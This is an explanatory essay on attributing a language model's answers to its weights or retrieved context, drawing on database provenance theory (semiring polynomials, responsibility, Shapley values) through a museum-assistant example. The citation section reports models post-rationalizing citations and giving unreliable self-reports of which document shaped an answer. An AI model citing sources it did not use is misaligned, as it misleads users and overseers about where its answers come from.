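# Telling what a model's weights did from what its retrieved context did

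## Where an AI system's answer can come from

Source attribution for a language model is the task of working out where a given output came from. A language model is a program that produces text, and the systems people build around one usually supply it with more than a question, such as standing instructions, documents from a collection, or the results of searches and calculations. An answer can draw on any of these, as well as on what the model retained from its training. The text may be the same either way, so readers have to infer the source.

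### Weights and context

A model's weights are numbers set during training that don't change while the model is in use. They hold what the model knows and determine how it processes text. *Parametric* describes whatever comes from the weights rather than from text supplied with the question. The context is all the text the model has in front of it when it answers, including the question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes how documents in the context make up for outdated or missing knowledge in the weights, and how models often ignore documents that conflict with what they learned in training.

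A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text so far and starts again. Let X be the question, C the rest of the supplied text, and y₁ to y_T the tokens of a response Y. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write the probability of the response as a product, which in full is:

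p(Y | C, X) = p(y₁ | C, X) × p(y₂ | C, X, y₁) × … × p(y_T | C, X, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The weights are part of the function p and the context is its input, so both are involved in producing every token. A model that copies a date from a brochure still needs its weights to find the date, match it to the question and build a sentence around it. Attribution is the narrower task of identifying where particular content, such as the year, came from.

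The context can contain several kinds of text. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's question. Retrieved documents come from a corpus, the collection that the system can search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a default arrangement in which software splits the corpus into passages ahead of time, searches for the best matches when a question arrives, and joins them to the question in one prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is appealing because an operator can update the corpus without changing the model. Tool results enter the context in much the same way. The model writes a request, such as a calculation, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the context as text.

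In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so the weights affect which documents reach the context as well as how the model reads them. A few systems do not put documents in the prompt at all. P-RAG, one of those in the survey, turns each document into a small change to the weights and merges that change in when the document is relevant, which makes it hard to distinguish weights from context. The default arrangement keeps the two separate, but the context is still one long run of tokens, and ordinary generation does not record which part of the context supplied which word.

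### The museum assistant

Suppose that a museum runs an assistant on its website, and a visitor asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The assistant answers 1889.

Retrieval has put two documents in the context. A brochure, d1, states the year. A catalogue entry, d2, gives an exhibition code instead of a date. The system prompt, s, contains the museum staff's key to these codes, which lists this one as 1889. The model would also have answered 1889 without the documents, because its weights hold the date.

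So the year is available from the weights, from d1, and from d2 read together with s. The answer is still 1889 if we remove any one of d1, d2, or the key in s, and even if we remove everything except the question, as in a closed-book run. Somebody who removed the sources one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The answer is overdetermined, meaning that two or more sources would each have produced it alone.

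It is not a curiosity of museums. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage of software documentation which correctly says that a certain command works in version 1.x of pandas, a library for data analysis. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage barely affects the response, and a method that scores passages by the effect of deletion may put it near zero. A reader of that score cannot tell whether the passage was irrelevant or merely redundant. (The four scoring methods that they tested separated passages already covered by the weights from new ones about as well as a coin toss.)

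### What "which source did it?" can mean

Part of the trouble is that the question has several meanings, and the museum's sources fare differently under each.

One meaning is necessity. Trinh and colleagues count a passage as necessary when removing it from the full context makes the answer wrong. By this test, nothing in the museum's context is necessary. Another meaning is sufficiency. A passage is sufficient when the model can still answer correctly from it, or from a small selection that includes it, after the rest of the context is removed. The brochure looks sufficient, and the catalogue entry looks sufficient only together with the system prompt, but the test cannot show this on the museum's model. The assistant would still answer 1889 if its only context were a page of opening hours, so the opening hours also meet the definition. Trinh and colleagues correct for this by subtracting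 the model's score with no context, and by measuring on a version of the model that has not had the relevant training. This works in a laboratory, but a museum has no copy of its model that wasn't trained on facts about the Eiffel Tower.

They also separate the effect of a passage's *text* from the role of the *knowledge* in it. Here the text of d1 makes no visible difference, but the answer needs the knowledge in d1. The effect and the role are the same when the weights don't hold a fact and only one passage supplies it, but they differ once the weights hold the fact too.

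The model may have copied the year from the brochure even if it could have answered without it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes this as the gap between what a model knew and what it used, and calls telling the two apart an open problem. A closed-book run shows what the model knew, but not what it used for this answer.

A closed-book run is still the sensible place to begin. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) starts with closed-book runs and keeps only the questions that the model gets right, since an error the model would have made anyway is not evidence against the documents. For Tang and colleagues, an evaluator may credit retrieval with a gain in correctness on a question only if the model could not answer correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. The museum's brochure meets neither condition,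 because the assistant could answer correctly without it and gave the same answer with it. That seems right as a rule about gains, since the brochure did not make the assistant more accurate, but it does not prove that the model never used the brochure.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested on 200 questions whether a model can report which document most affected its decision. The experimenters asked the model to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most, then removed each document in turn and recorded which removal moved the model's probabilities furthest. They concluded that self-reports are too unreliable to show which document mattered, and used causal methods for the rest of their experiments.

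### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) distinguishes two uses of the word "attribution", and much of the literature relies on this distinction. *Corroborative* attribution identifies a source that agrees with the output. The source may match the output word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. *Contributive* attribution identifies a source that caused the output, or measures how much the source affected it.

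Their definition of the contributive kind covers training texts and compares the actual model with one trained without the text in question. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. On one version of the test, a training text contributed if the model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters", which is the same fact in other units. In an appendix, they extend the idea to the context by comparing the model's answer with what it would have written if a given source had not been in the prompt.

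*ContextCite* (2024), which introduced a method for scoring passages, uses this second comparison and gives a good reason for it. If the model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search for corroboration may find nothing, because nothing in the context supports the false statement. A contributive method should find the misread passage, which is the one a person needs to see.

Sources that corroborate an answer would still corroborate it if a different model had given it. The brochure corroborates 1889, and so does any encyclopedia on the visitor's shelf. Contribution, however, depends on the model. In the museum example, d1 fully corroborates the answer but contributes nothing to it if contribution is tested by removing d1.

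A statement with a citation may still have come from the model's weights. Abbas and colleagues point out that readers naturally assume both that the cited passage supports the statement and that the statement came from the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two properties in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on the statement.

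Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document says that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already had the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, the output is identical, but the citation is correct for the wrong reason, which they call post-rationalization. Citing the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin" would be both post-rationalized and incorrect. Some systems post-rationalize by design, because they write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely with the model and the test. Abbas and colleagues report 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims, while Wallat and colleagues report up to 57% of citations.

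The causal part of the definition is the difficult one. If a document had a causal effect only when removing it changed the answer, no citation in the museum example could be faithful, even one to a brochure that the model did copy from. Wallat and colleagues allow for such cases. They require that altering the relevant information in a faithfully cited document changes either the statement or the way the model reaches it, for instance by making the model fall back on memory. That condition is reasonable, but nobody can check the second half by looking at the answer.

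### Why the source matters

If every answer were right, little would hang on any of this. Suppose instead that the assistant answers 1887.

If the brochure has a misprint, the museum can correct or remove that one document. If the key in the system prompt is wrong, somebody can edit a line, though the same line may affect answers about other exhibits. An error in the weights is harder to fix. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen texts) requires access to the weights, which commercial providers often withhold. Tang and colleagues add that its cost grows with the amount of data and that it degrades abilities the model already had. Other methods edit single facts in the weights, but somebody first has to find out what to edit, and Augenstein warns that the changes can spread to facts nobody meant to touch and that rarer knowledge can be lost.

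Fixing the wrong source can leave an error in place without anyone noticing why. Removing the brochure won't correct an error that is also in the weights. Correcting the brochure may or may not help, depending on which source the model follows when they disagree. Retraining doesn't protect against bad documents, and even good documents can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found that 37.8% of its answers to questions it had answered correctly with no documents departed from the correct answer after clean retrieval.

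The same distinction applies to an assistant's behavior. An assistant that gives dangerous advice may have learned it in training, followed an operator's instruction, or repeated a stranger's web page, and a different party would need to fix the problem in each case. Users probably can't be relied on to tell these sources apart themselves. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers used an interface that matched each claim in an answer to evidence in the source papers. They trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but still relied on its text.

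When the weights are the source of an answer, a further question is which training texts put the fact there. Researchers usually treat this as a separate problem, called data attribution. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) distinguishes it from context attribution, which values the sources in a prompt by their effect on one output. In *DataDignity*, a current example of data attribution, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented things, trained nine open models further on them, and asked each model short questions about their contents. Attribution methods then ranked the articles by how likely they were to support the answer. The best of eleven existing text-matching methods, chosen separately for each model and style of question, placed a right article in its top ten 37.3% of the time on average.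 A ranker the researchers trained themselves reached 52.2%, partly by learning from decoy articles that kept the topic and wording of the original but lacked the fact, though it reached only 17.7% on indirectly worded questions. They also caution that a high rank is evidence of support and does not establish that the article caused the output, which puts the method closer to corroboration than to contribution.

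## How databases record the origin of an answer

The museum's problem is easier to solve in a database, which computes an answer from stored data by explicit steps, so software can record what went into each step. Researchers call this record *provenance*, a term from the art world, where it means a work's ownership history. Glavic (2021), in *Data Provenance*, dates the research topic to the late 1990s and surveys the kinds of record that researchers have proposed since.

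### Tables, queries and witnesses

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row, or *tuple*, represents one fact, for example that a student named Peter drinks three cups of coffee a day. A *query* is a request that builds a new table from the stored ones, and most queries combine a few basic operations. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, and projection keeps only some of the columns. Union puts the rows of two tables together, and a join pairs rows from two tables that have the same value in a shared column.

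In Glavic's opening example, one table lists three students and another lists three teachers, with the number of cups each person drinks per day. The query asks for the names of people who drink more than one cup. "Peter" appears once in the answer, but there are two Peters, a student who drinks three cups and a teacher who drinks two. The name stays in the answer unless both rows are deleted. "Aishe", by contrast, depends on a single row.

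The simplest record of this is *lineage*, the set of all input rows that contributed to an answer. Peter's lineage contains both rows. But a query that needed both rows would have the same lineage, so we can't tell from lineage alone whether deleting one row would remove the answer.

*Why-provenance* records each alternative source of an answer separately. A witness for an answer t to a query Q over a database D is any subset D′ of D from which the query still produces t. Most witnesses contain irrelevant rows, so the interesting ones are the minimal witnesses, which contain no smaller witness. The answer Peter has two minimal witnesses, the student row alone and the teacher row alone.

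*Where-provenance* lists the cells that a value in the answer was copied from. For "Peter", these are the two name cells. The coffee figures are the reason he is in the answer, but they are not in his where-provenance because the query tested them without copying them.

### Adding and multiplying tags

*How-provenance* goes further and records how the inputs were combined. The standard form of it comes from Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*. They noticed that researchers had written separate algorithms for duplicate rows, uncertain rows, probabilities and lineage, and that all of these algorithms did much the same arithmetic. Their general version attaches a tag to every tuple and has two main rules:

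- When a join combines two tuples, multiply their tags.
- When a union or projection produces the same tuple in more than one way, add the tags.

A tag of 0 means the tuple is absent, and a tag of 1 means it is present with nothing more to record. Selection multiplies a tuple's tag by 1 if the tuple meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't.

The tags can be numbers, sets, logical formulas or something else, as long as they form a *commutative semiring*. This is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey these laws: order and grouping don't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction and division need not exist. Green and colleagues proved that certain standard identities between queries, such as the rule that a join distributes over a union, hold for tagged tables if and only if the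 tags form a commutative semiring. Database software uses identities like these to rearrange queries for speed, so if the tags violated them, the recorded origin of an answer could change whenever the software picked a different plan.

Their worked example uses one table with three rows, tagged p, r and s.

| Tag | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

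The query has two branches. One joins the pairs in columns A and B to the pairs in columns B and C wherever the B values match. The other joins the pairs in A and C to the pairs in B and C wherever the C values match. The query then combines the results of both branches and keeps columns A and C.

Both branches produce the answer (d, e). In the first, the pair (d, b) from row r matches the pair (b, e), also from row r, so the tag is r·r. In the second, the pair (d, e) from row r matches two pairs that end in e, (b, e) from row r and (g, e) from row s, which gives the tags r·r and r·s. Adding the tags from both branches gives 2r² + rs. The same procedure gives 2s² + rs for the answer (f, e). The full result follows.

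| Answer | Lineage | Polynomial | Copies if p = 2, r = 5, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | {p} | 2p² | 8 |
| (a, e) | {p, r} | pr | 10 |
| (d, c) | {p, r} | pr | 10 |
| (d, e) | {r, s} | 2r² + rs | 55 |
| (f, e) | {r, s} | 2s² + rs | 7 |

These formulas are called *provenance polynomials*. Each term is a way of deriving the answer, and each variable is a source. The polynomial 2r² + rs means the query derives (d, e) in three ways, two of which use row r twice and one of which uses r and s together.

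The last two answers have the same lineage, {r, s}, but row r alone is enough to produce (d, e), and row s alone is enough to produce (f, e). If r were unreliable, (d, e) would be in doubt but (f, e) would not, and the lineage does not show this difference.

The other records are mostly simplified versions of the polynomial. Without its coefficients and exponents, 2r² + rs becomes r + rs, which is the why-provenance {r}, {r, s}. If we also drop every term that contains a smaller one, only the minimal witness {r} remains. Merging all the terms into one set gives the lineage. For lineage, Green and colleagues used the empty set for both 0 and 1, which breaks the rule that multiplying by 0 gives 0. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) fixes this with a separate symbol for absent tuples. Where-provenance is the exception, since no semiring captures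 it.

A polynomial describes a particular computation, so the same answer can have different polynomials under two queries that always return the same results. Glavic gives the example of a table with the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3), which we can tag x and y. One query returns the table. Another joins the table to itself on the first column and keeps the original two columns, which returns the same table. The answer (1, 2) has the polynomial x under the first query and x² + xy under the second. Its lineage also differs, because the join brings in y. The minimal witness is x in both cases, because it depends only on which inputs suffice and not on how the query is written.

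### One polynomial for many questions

The main theorem about provenance polynomials is that they are *universal*. Let N[X] be the set of polynomials whose variables are the tags in X and whose coefficients are whole numbers, 0 or greater. Take any commutative semiring K, and let v assign a value in K to each tag. Then there is exactly one way to extend v to all of N[X] that respects addition, multiplication, 0 and 1. Green and colleagues call this extension Eval_v. For any query q built from the operations above,

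q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄))

where R is the table tagged with the values in K, and R̄ is the same table with each row tagged by its own name. In other words, running the query once with names and substituting values afterwards gives the same result as running it with those values from the start.

An analyst can therefore compute the polynomial once and use it for questions that nobody had in mind at the time. *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic* (Grädel and Tannen, 2024) lists semirings for counting, cost, confidence and access restrictions. Several of them give the following results for the two answers above, with invented values for r and s.

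| Question | Addition becomes | Multiplication becomes | r, s | (d, e) | (f, e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer survive if we delete s? | or | and | true, false | yes | no |
| How many copies are there? | + | × | 5, 1 | 55 | 7 |
| What does the cheapest derivation cost? | minimum | + | 3, 10 | 6 | 13 |
| How much confidence does the best derivation deserve? | maximum | × | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
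| What clearance does a reader need? | less restrictive | more restrictive | public, secret | public | secret |

The theorem guarantees that the substitution is correct for the chosen semiring, but not that the semiring suits the question. The confidence in (d, e) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because the derivation uses row r twice. If 0.9 is the probability that row r is correct, this counts the same risk twice. To find the probability of (d, e), one should first simplify the polynomial as a logical formula. "r, or both r and s" is equivalent to "r", so the probability is 0.9.

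### Causes and responsibility

A polynomial lists the ways of deriving an answer but does not rank the sources, which is a practical problem when an answer has many derivations. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, describe a user who asks a film database for the genres of all films by directors named Burton. The user is thinking of Tim Burton, known for dark fantasies, and is surprised to see "Music" and "Musical" in the list. The lineage of these two answers contains 137 tuples, too many to read through.

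Their ranking adapts a definition from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2018 version). Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won 10 to 1. But if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the vote decisive. This gives 1/6 for each voter in the 11–0 election and 1 for each voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election.

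To apply this to a database, the analyst first decides which facts can receive credit. These are the *endogenous* facts, and the analyst takes the rest, the *exogenous* facts, as given. The choice depends on the purpose. Someone who suspects errors in the table of directors might make only the facts in that table endogenous.

An endogenous tuple is a *counterfactual cause* of an answer if removing it removes the answer. It is an *actual cause* if there is some set Γ of other endogenous tuples such that, once we remove Γ, the answer is still there but now depends on the tuple. Meliou and colleagues call Γ a *contingency set*. The tuple's responsibility is

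ρ = 1/(1 + k)

where k is the size of the smallest contingency set, and a tuple that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

Each of the two Peter rows has responsibility 1/2, because each becomes decisive once the other is deleted. In general, the causes of an answer are only part of its lineage. In the example with r and s, the answer (d, e) has one cause, row r, with responsibility 1. Row s is in the lineage but isn't a cause, because no deletion makes it decisive.

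For the "Musical" answer, Meliou and colleagues made the directors and films endogenous. The film *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical, tied for first, with responsibility 1/3. Two other directors named Burton, David and Humphrey, also made musicals, and removing both of them makes *Sweeney Todd* decisive. The three directors also scored 1/3, so the user can see that the surname was ambiguous. *Manon Lescaut*, one of Humphrey Burton's three musicals, scored only 1/5 because its smallest contingency set has four members: David Burton, Tim Burton and Humphrey's two other musicals. This ranking seems useful because the film itself matters less to the user than learning that there are several Burtons.

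How we divide facts into exogenous and endogenous can determine the result by itself. If we treat the teachers' table as exogenous, the student Peter's row has responsibility 0 instead of 1/2, because its only possible contingency set includes a row from the teachers' table, and exogenous rows can't be removed.

In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Both throws are causes if the model of the situation has only the two throws and the broken bottle, but if it also represents which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw has responsibility 1/2 and Billy's has 0. A database query has nothing that corresponds to one rock arriving first. Its alternative derivations all hold at once, so the two Peters share the credit equally, and there is no further fact about which row actually produced the name.

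### The Shapley value

Responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency set, however many others there are. The *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, is calculated from every possible set. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) treats the endogenous facts as the players and the answer as the proceeds.

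Suppose that we start with only the exogenous facts and add the endogenous ones in random order. At some point we add the fact f, and this may or may not change the result. The Shapley value of f is the average change it causes over all orders. Write Dx for the exogenous facts, Dn for the endogenous ones and m for the number of endogenous facts. Let q be 1 when the query yields the answer and 0 when it does not. Then

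Shapley(f) = Σ [ |E|! × (m − |E| − 1)! / m! ] × [ q(Dx ∪ E ∪ {f}) − q(Dx ∪ E) ]

where the sum runs over all sets E of endogenous facts that do not include f. The second bracket is the change that f makes when the facts in E are already there. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the facts in E come before f.

Livshits and colleagues illustrate this with a network in which six links form three separate routes from a to b. The link e1 is a direct route, e2 and e3 form a second, and e4, e5 and e6 form a third. The query asks whether any route exists. When the links are added one at a time, e1 completes the first route in 420 of the 720 possible orders, so its Shapley value is 420/720, or 35/60. The table compares this with two other measures, whose values follow from their definitions.

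| Link | Shapley value | Responsibility | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 35/60 | 1/3 | 21/32 |
| e2, e3 (each) | 8/60 | 1/3 | 7/32 |
| e4, e5, e6 (each) | 3/60 | 1/3 | 3/32 |

All six links have the same responsibility, because in every case we have to break two other routes. The Shapley value and the *causal effect* both give the most credit to the link that works alone. To compute a link's causal effect, we keep or remove each of the other links by a fair coin toss and measure how much including the link raises the chance of an answer. Livshits and colleagues show that the causal effect equals the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power.

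The Shapley values in the table add up to 1, and the causal effects don't. This is an instance of a general identity, which Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues (2024), in *The Shapley Value in Database Management*, state as

q(D) = q(Dx) + Σ Shapley(f)

with the sum over all endogenous facts. The result on the whole database equals the result from the exogenous facts alone, plus the shares of the endogenous ones. If the exogenous facts already yield the answer, nothing remains to share, and the Shapley values sum to zero.

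The method also works for queries that return numbers. In the running example of Livshits and colleagues, the papers in a database of researchers have 40 citations in total. Alice wrote two papers alone, with 20 citations in total. Cathy's two papers also have 20 citations, 12 for one she wrote alone and 8 for one she wrote with Bob and David. Removing Bob from the database doesn't change the total, because his two coauthors are still in it. His Shapley value is 8/3, a third of the paper's citations. Cathy's is 44/3 and Alice's is 20. Responsibility is not designed for such queries, because it depends on whether an answer appears or disappears.

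Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only measure that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable players get equal shares. This is a good argument for using it if those are the conditions one wants. Livshits and colleagues favor the Shapley value but acknowledge that nobody has yet established which measure is right for facts in a database.

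### Queries that depend on what is absent

Selection, projection, union and join are *monotone*, meaning that adding facts never removes an answer. Many ordinary questions are not monotone, such as asking for the names of students that no teacher shares. The name Peter is missing from that answer because there is a teacher named Peter, and it would appear if somebody deleted the teacher's row.

The measures above work here up to a point. If both Peter rows are endogenous, the student's row has a Shapley value of 1/2 and the teacher's has −1/2, which sum to 0, as they should for a name that isn't in the answer. Lineage works poorly in this case. Under the usual definition, Aishe's lineage would contain her own row and every row of the teachers' table, because she is in the answer only if no teacher is named Aishe.

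Polynomials cannot express "and this fact is absent". One remedy is to add a kind of subtraction to the semiring, called *monus* and written ⊖. For counts, a ⊖ b is a − b, or 0 if that would be negative. For polynomials, the same rule applies to the coefficient of each term. If x is the tag of the student Peter and y is the tag of the teacher, Peter's polynomial is x ⊖ y, which equals x because x has no y term to subtract from. Setting both tags to 1 then gives one copy of Peter, but the correct number is 1 ⊖ 1 = 0. The universality theorem therefore fails for ordinary polynomials when a query uses monus. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a provenance system that avoids this by storing x ⊖ y as an unevaluated expression until the user chooses a semiring.

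Monus is also easy to get wrong. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, list its properties in twelve semirings, with computer-checked proofs, and correct several errors in earlier papers. One error was the claim that multiplication distributes over monus for polynomials. It does not, because (x + y)(x ⊖ y) is x² + xy if we subtract first, but x² if we multiply out first.

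Grädel and Tannen (2017), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, instead give each fact two tags, p for its presence and p̄ for its absence, and set p · p̄ = 0 because a fact can't be both present and absent. Before assigning tags, they rewrite the query so that "not" applies only to single facts. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B". As *PUG* (2018) explains, this removes the need for a subtraction operation. Peter's polynomial is now x · ȳ, which becomes 0 when the teacher's row is present.

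Their worked example is a network of one-way links between points a, b and c. A point is dominant if it has a link to every other point and none back, and the claim to be explained is that no point is dominant. The polynomial is

p · (r̄ + t) · (1 + q + s̄)

with one factor for each point. Point b is not dominant because a has a link to it (p). Point a is not dominant because it has no link to c (r̄) or because b has a link to it (t). For c there are three possible reasons, one of which has the tag 1 because it rests on an absence that Grädel and Tannen chose not to track. Multiplied out, this gives six terms, and each is a separate proof of the claim. If we have confidence 0.9 in p and q, 0.6 in the two absences and 0.2 in t, the best proof has confidence 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54.

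Paired tags restore a form of universality, and an analyst can also use them to work backward from a claim to the facts that would have to be present or absent for it to hold. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) points out that the provenance of a statement does not in general determine the provenance of its negation, so each has to be worked out separately. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) constructs paired versions of why-provenance and of logical formulas, but leaves out lineage because it doesn't fit the construction.

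### Totals and computing time

Counts and sums cause a different difficulty. Suppose a query asks for the cities where at least two employees work, and three employees, tagged t3, t5 and t6, work in Paris. If we write the query as a join that finds pairs of employees in the same city, the polynomial for Paris is t3·t5 + t5·t6 + t3·t6. Most people would instead count the employees in each city and keep the cities where the count is at least 2. But the count depends on which rows are present, and the tags are meant to leave that undecided.

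Earlier work put the comparison into the tag as a symbol, which nobody could evaluate in many semirings. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues instead go through the possible combinations of present and absent rows and build the tag from those that satisfy the comparison. For counts, their method is guaranteed to agree with the join when multiplication distributes over monus and 1 + a = 1, which means that an extra derivation adds nothing to a fact that is already certain. Six of the twelve semirings meet both conditions. Polynomials and why-provenance do not, so the guarantee does not cover some of the most informative records.

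Recording provenance takes a manageable amount of extra time. With ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database, queries take about two to three times as long. Computing numbers from the record can be much harder. Finding the probability of an answer is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, and exact methods can take exponential time.

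How hard it is to compute responsibility and Shapley values depends on the query. Meliou and colleagues proved that one can always find the causes of an answer to a join query in polynomial time, but that computing their responsibility is NP-hard for some queries. Livshits and colleagues show that exact Shapley values are easy to compute for the query "is there an author with a publication?" but intractable for the similar query "is there an author with a publication that appears in the citations table?"

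Shapley values are much easier to approximate. Livshits and colleagues show that, for queries built from joins and unions, random sampling can estimate them efficiently to any chosen relative accuracy. The method adds the facts in a random order, records whether adding f changed the answer, and repeats. It only requires rerunning the query on chosen subsets of the facts, so it can also be tried on a language model, whose internal steps are not available as a query.

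## Treating the weights as one more source

The museum assistant could get 1889 from its weights, from the brochure (d1), or from the catalogue entry (d2) read with the key in the system prompt (s). If we write w for the date as stored in the weights, we can set this out as a provenance polynomial:

w + d1 + s·d2

As in a database, the plus signs separate alternative ways to reach the answer, and the product joins two sources that work only together.

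This is an analogy, because Green and colleagues proved their theorems for queries built from relational operations, and a language model doesn't run such a query. Other researchers have proposed parts of this idea. *PAGR* (2026), a proposed framework for retrieval, applies provenance polynomials to certified facts but has no variable for information stored in the model's weights. In *Reimagining Retrieval Augmented Language Models for Answering Queries*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to trace answers to training data as well as retrieved text, but they suggested polynomials only for the part of their system that runs database queries.

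### Dividing the credit

Leave-one-out scoring, which removes one source at a time, gives all four of the museum's sources a score of 0.

| Source | Leave-one-out | Responsibility | Shapley value | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (date in the weights) | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| d1 (brochure) | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| s (key in the system prompt) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| d2 (catalogue entry) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/8 |

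To make w decisive, we have to remove d1 and break the pair by removing s or d2. The smallest contingency set therefore has two members, and the responsibility of w is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. To make s decisive, we have to remove w and d1, which gives 1/3 again. Responsibility therefore gives the same score to a brochure that states the year outright and a key that is useless without the catalogue.

The Shapley value does. Four sources can arrive in 24 orders. The weights complete the answer if they come first (6 orders) or if they come second, after s or d2 (4 orders), so their share is 10/24, or 5/12. The same goes for the brochure. The key completes the answer only if it comes second, right after the catalogue entry, which happens in 2 orders. For the causal effect, we count combinations of the other sources instead of orders: w makes a difference in three of the eight, and s in one. (That column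 adds up to 1 only by coincidence.)

All this treats w as endogenous, meaning that it is one of the sources that can receive credit. The museum can edit its documents and its system prompt but not the weights, so it might prefer to take the model as given. Every other source then gets 0 under every measure. Meliou and colleagues find causes by setting each exogenous fact to "true" and looking at what remains of the formula. Here that leaves "true, or d1, or s and d2", which is true whatever we do to the documents, so no causes remain. If the museum instead takes only the system prompt as given, the formula becomes w + d1 + d2, and the catalogue entry's Shapley value rises from 1/12 to 1/3, although the assistant works the same way in every case.

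The shares also depend on how finely we divide the sources. Suppose the model learned the date from two training texts, either of which would have been enough. If we replace w with t1 + t2, the brochure's Shapley value falls from 5/12 to 3/10, while the training texts' combined share is 6/10, up from 5/12 for w. Real training texts probably don't add up so simply. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) notes that a model has to see a fact many times to remember it reliably, so a single text may contribute nothing until there are enough others.

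### Sums and products

Suppose the museum withdraws the brochure. We set d1 to 0, which leaves w + s·d2, and predict that the assistant will still answer 1889. If the museum also switches to a model that never learned the date, w is 0 too, and only s·d2 remains. We still predict 1889, but the assistant now needs both the catalogue entry and the key to answer. Deleting the line about exhibition codes from the system prompt would leave it unable to say when the Eiffel Tower was finished.

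For two sources a and b, the sum a + b means that either one is enough, and the product a·b means that both are necessary.

| Measure, for each source | a + b | a·b |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Causal effect | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value is the same in both columns. It splits the credit evenly whether the two sources duplicate each other or are useless without each other. A museum with only the Shapley values couldn't tell whether withdrawing a document would be harmless or would remove the answer. I think this is the best reason to want the formula itself and not just a score for each source.

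Whether a wrong answer comes from a product or a sum also affects how much has to be corrected. Correcting one source should be enough for a product, but every term of a sum has to be corrected. To stop the assistant from producing 1889, the museum would have to disable w, d1, and either s or d2. Because w has to be disabled, removing text from the context isn't enough.

### Where the comparison with a database breaks down

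A database keeps its data separate from its queries, so an administrator can delete every row and run the same query on new ones. But a language model uses the same weights to store facts and to process the documents. Zhao and colleagues say factual knowledge and linguistic ability are so intertwined in the weights that it is very hard to update one without affecting the other.

Let W stand for the weights as a whole. Every way of reaching the answer needs them, so the formula becomes W + W·d1 + W·s·d2, which simplifies in ordinary logic to W. The weights get all the credit and the documents get none. This is correct in that there would be no answer without a model, but it doesn't help a museum with a misprint in its brochure. The original formula avoids the problem by treating the ability to read as given and the stored date, w, as something that might be absent. But both are stored in the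 same weights, so nobody can set w to 0 without changing something else.

Four sources make sixteen combinations. The museum can test the eight that include w, and all eight return 1889. It can't test the other eight, which would show how the sources differ. Even if we assume that adding a source never removes the answer and that the assistant can't answer without any source, nineteen formulas fit the results, from w alone to w + d1 + s + d2. The example stipulates which formula is right, but a real museum can't do that.

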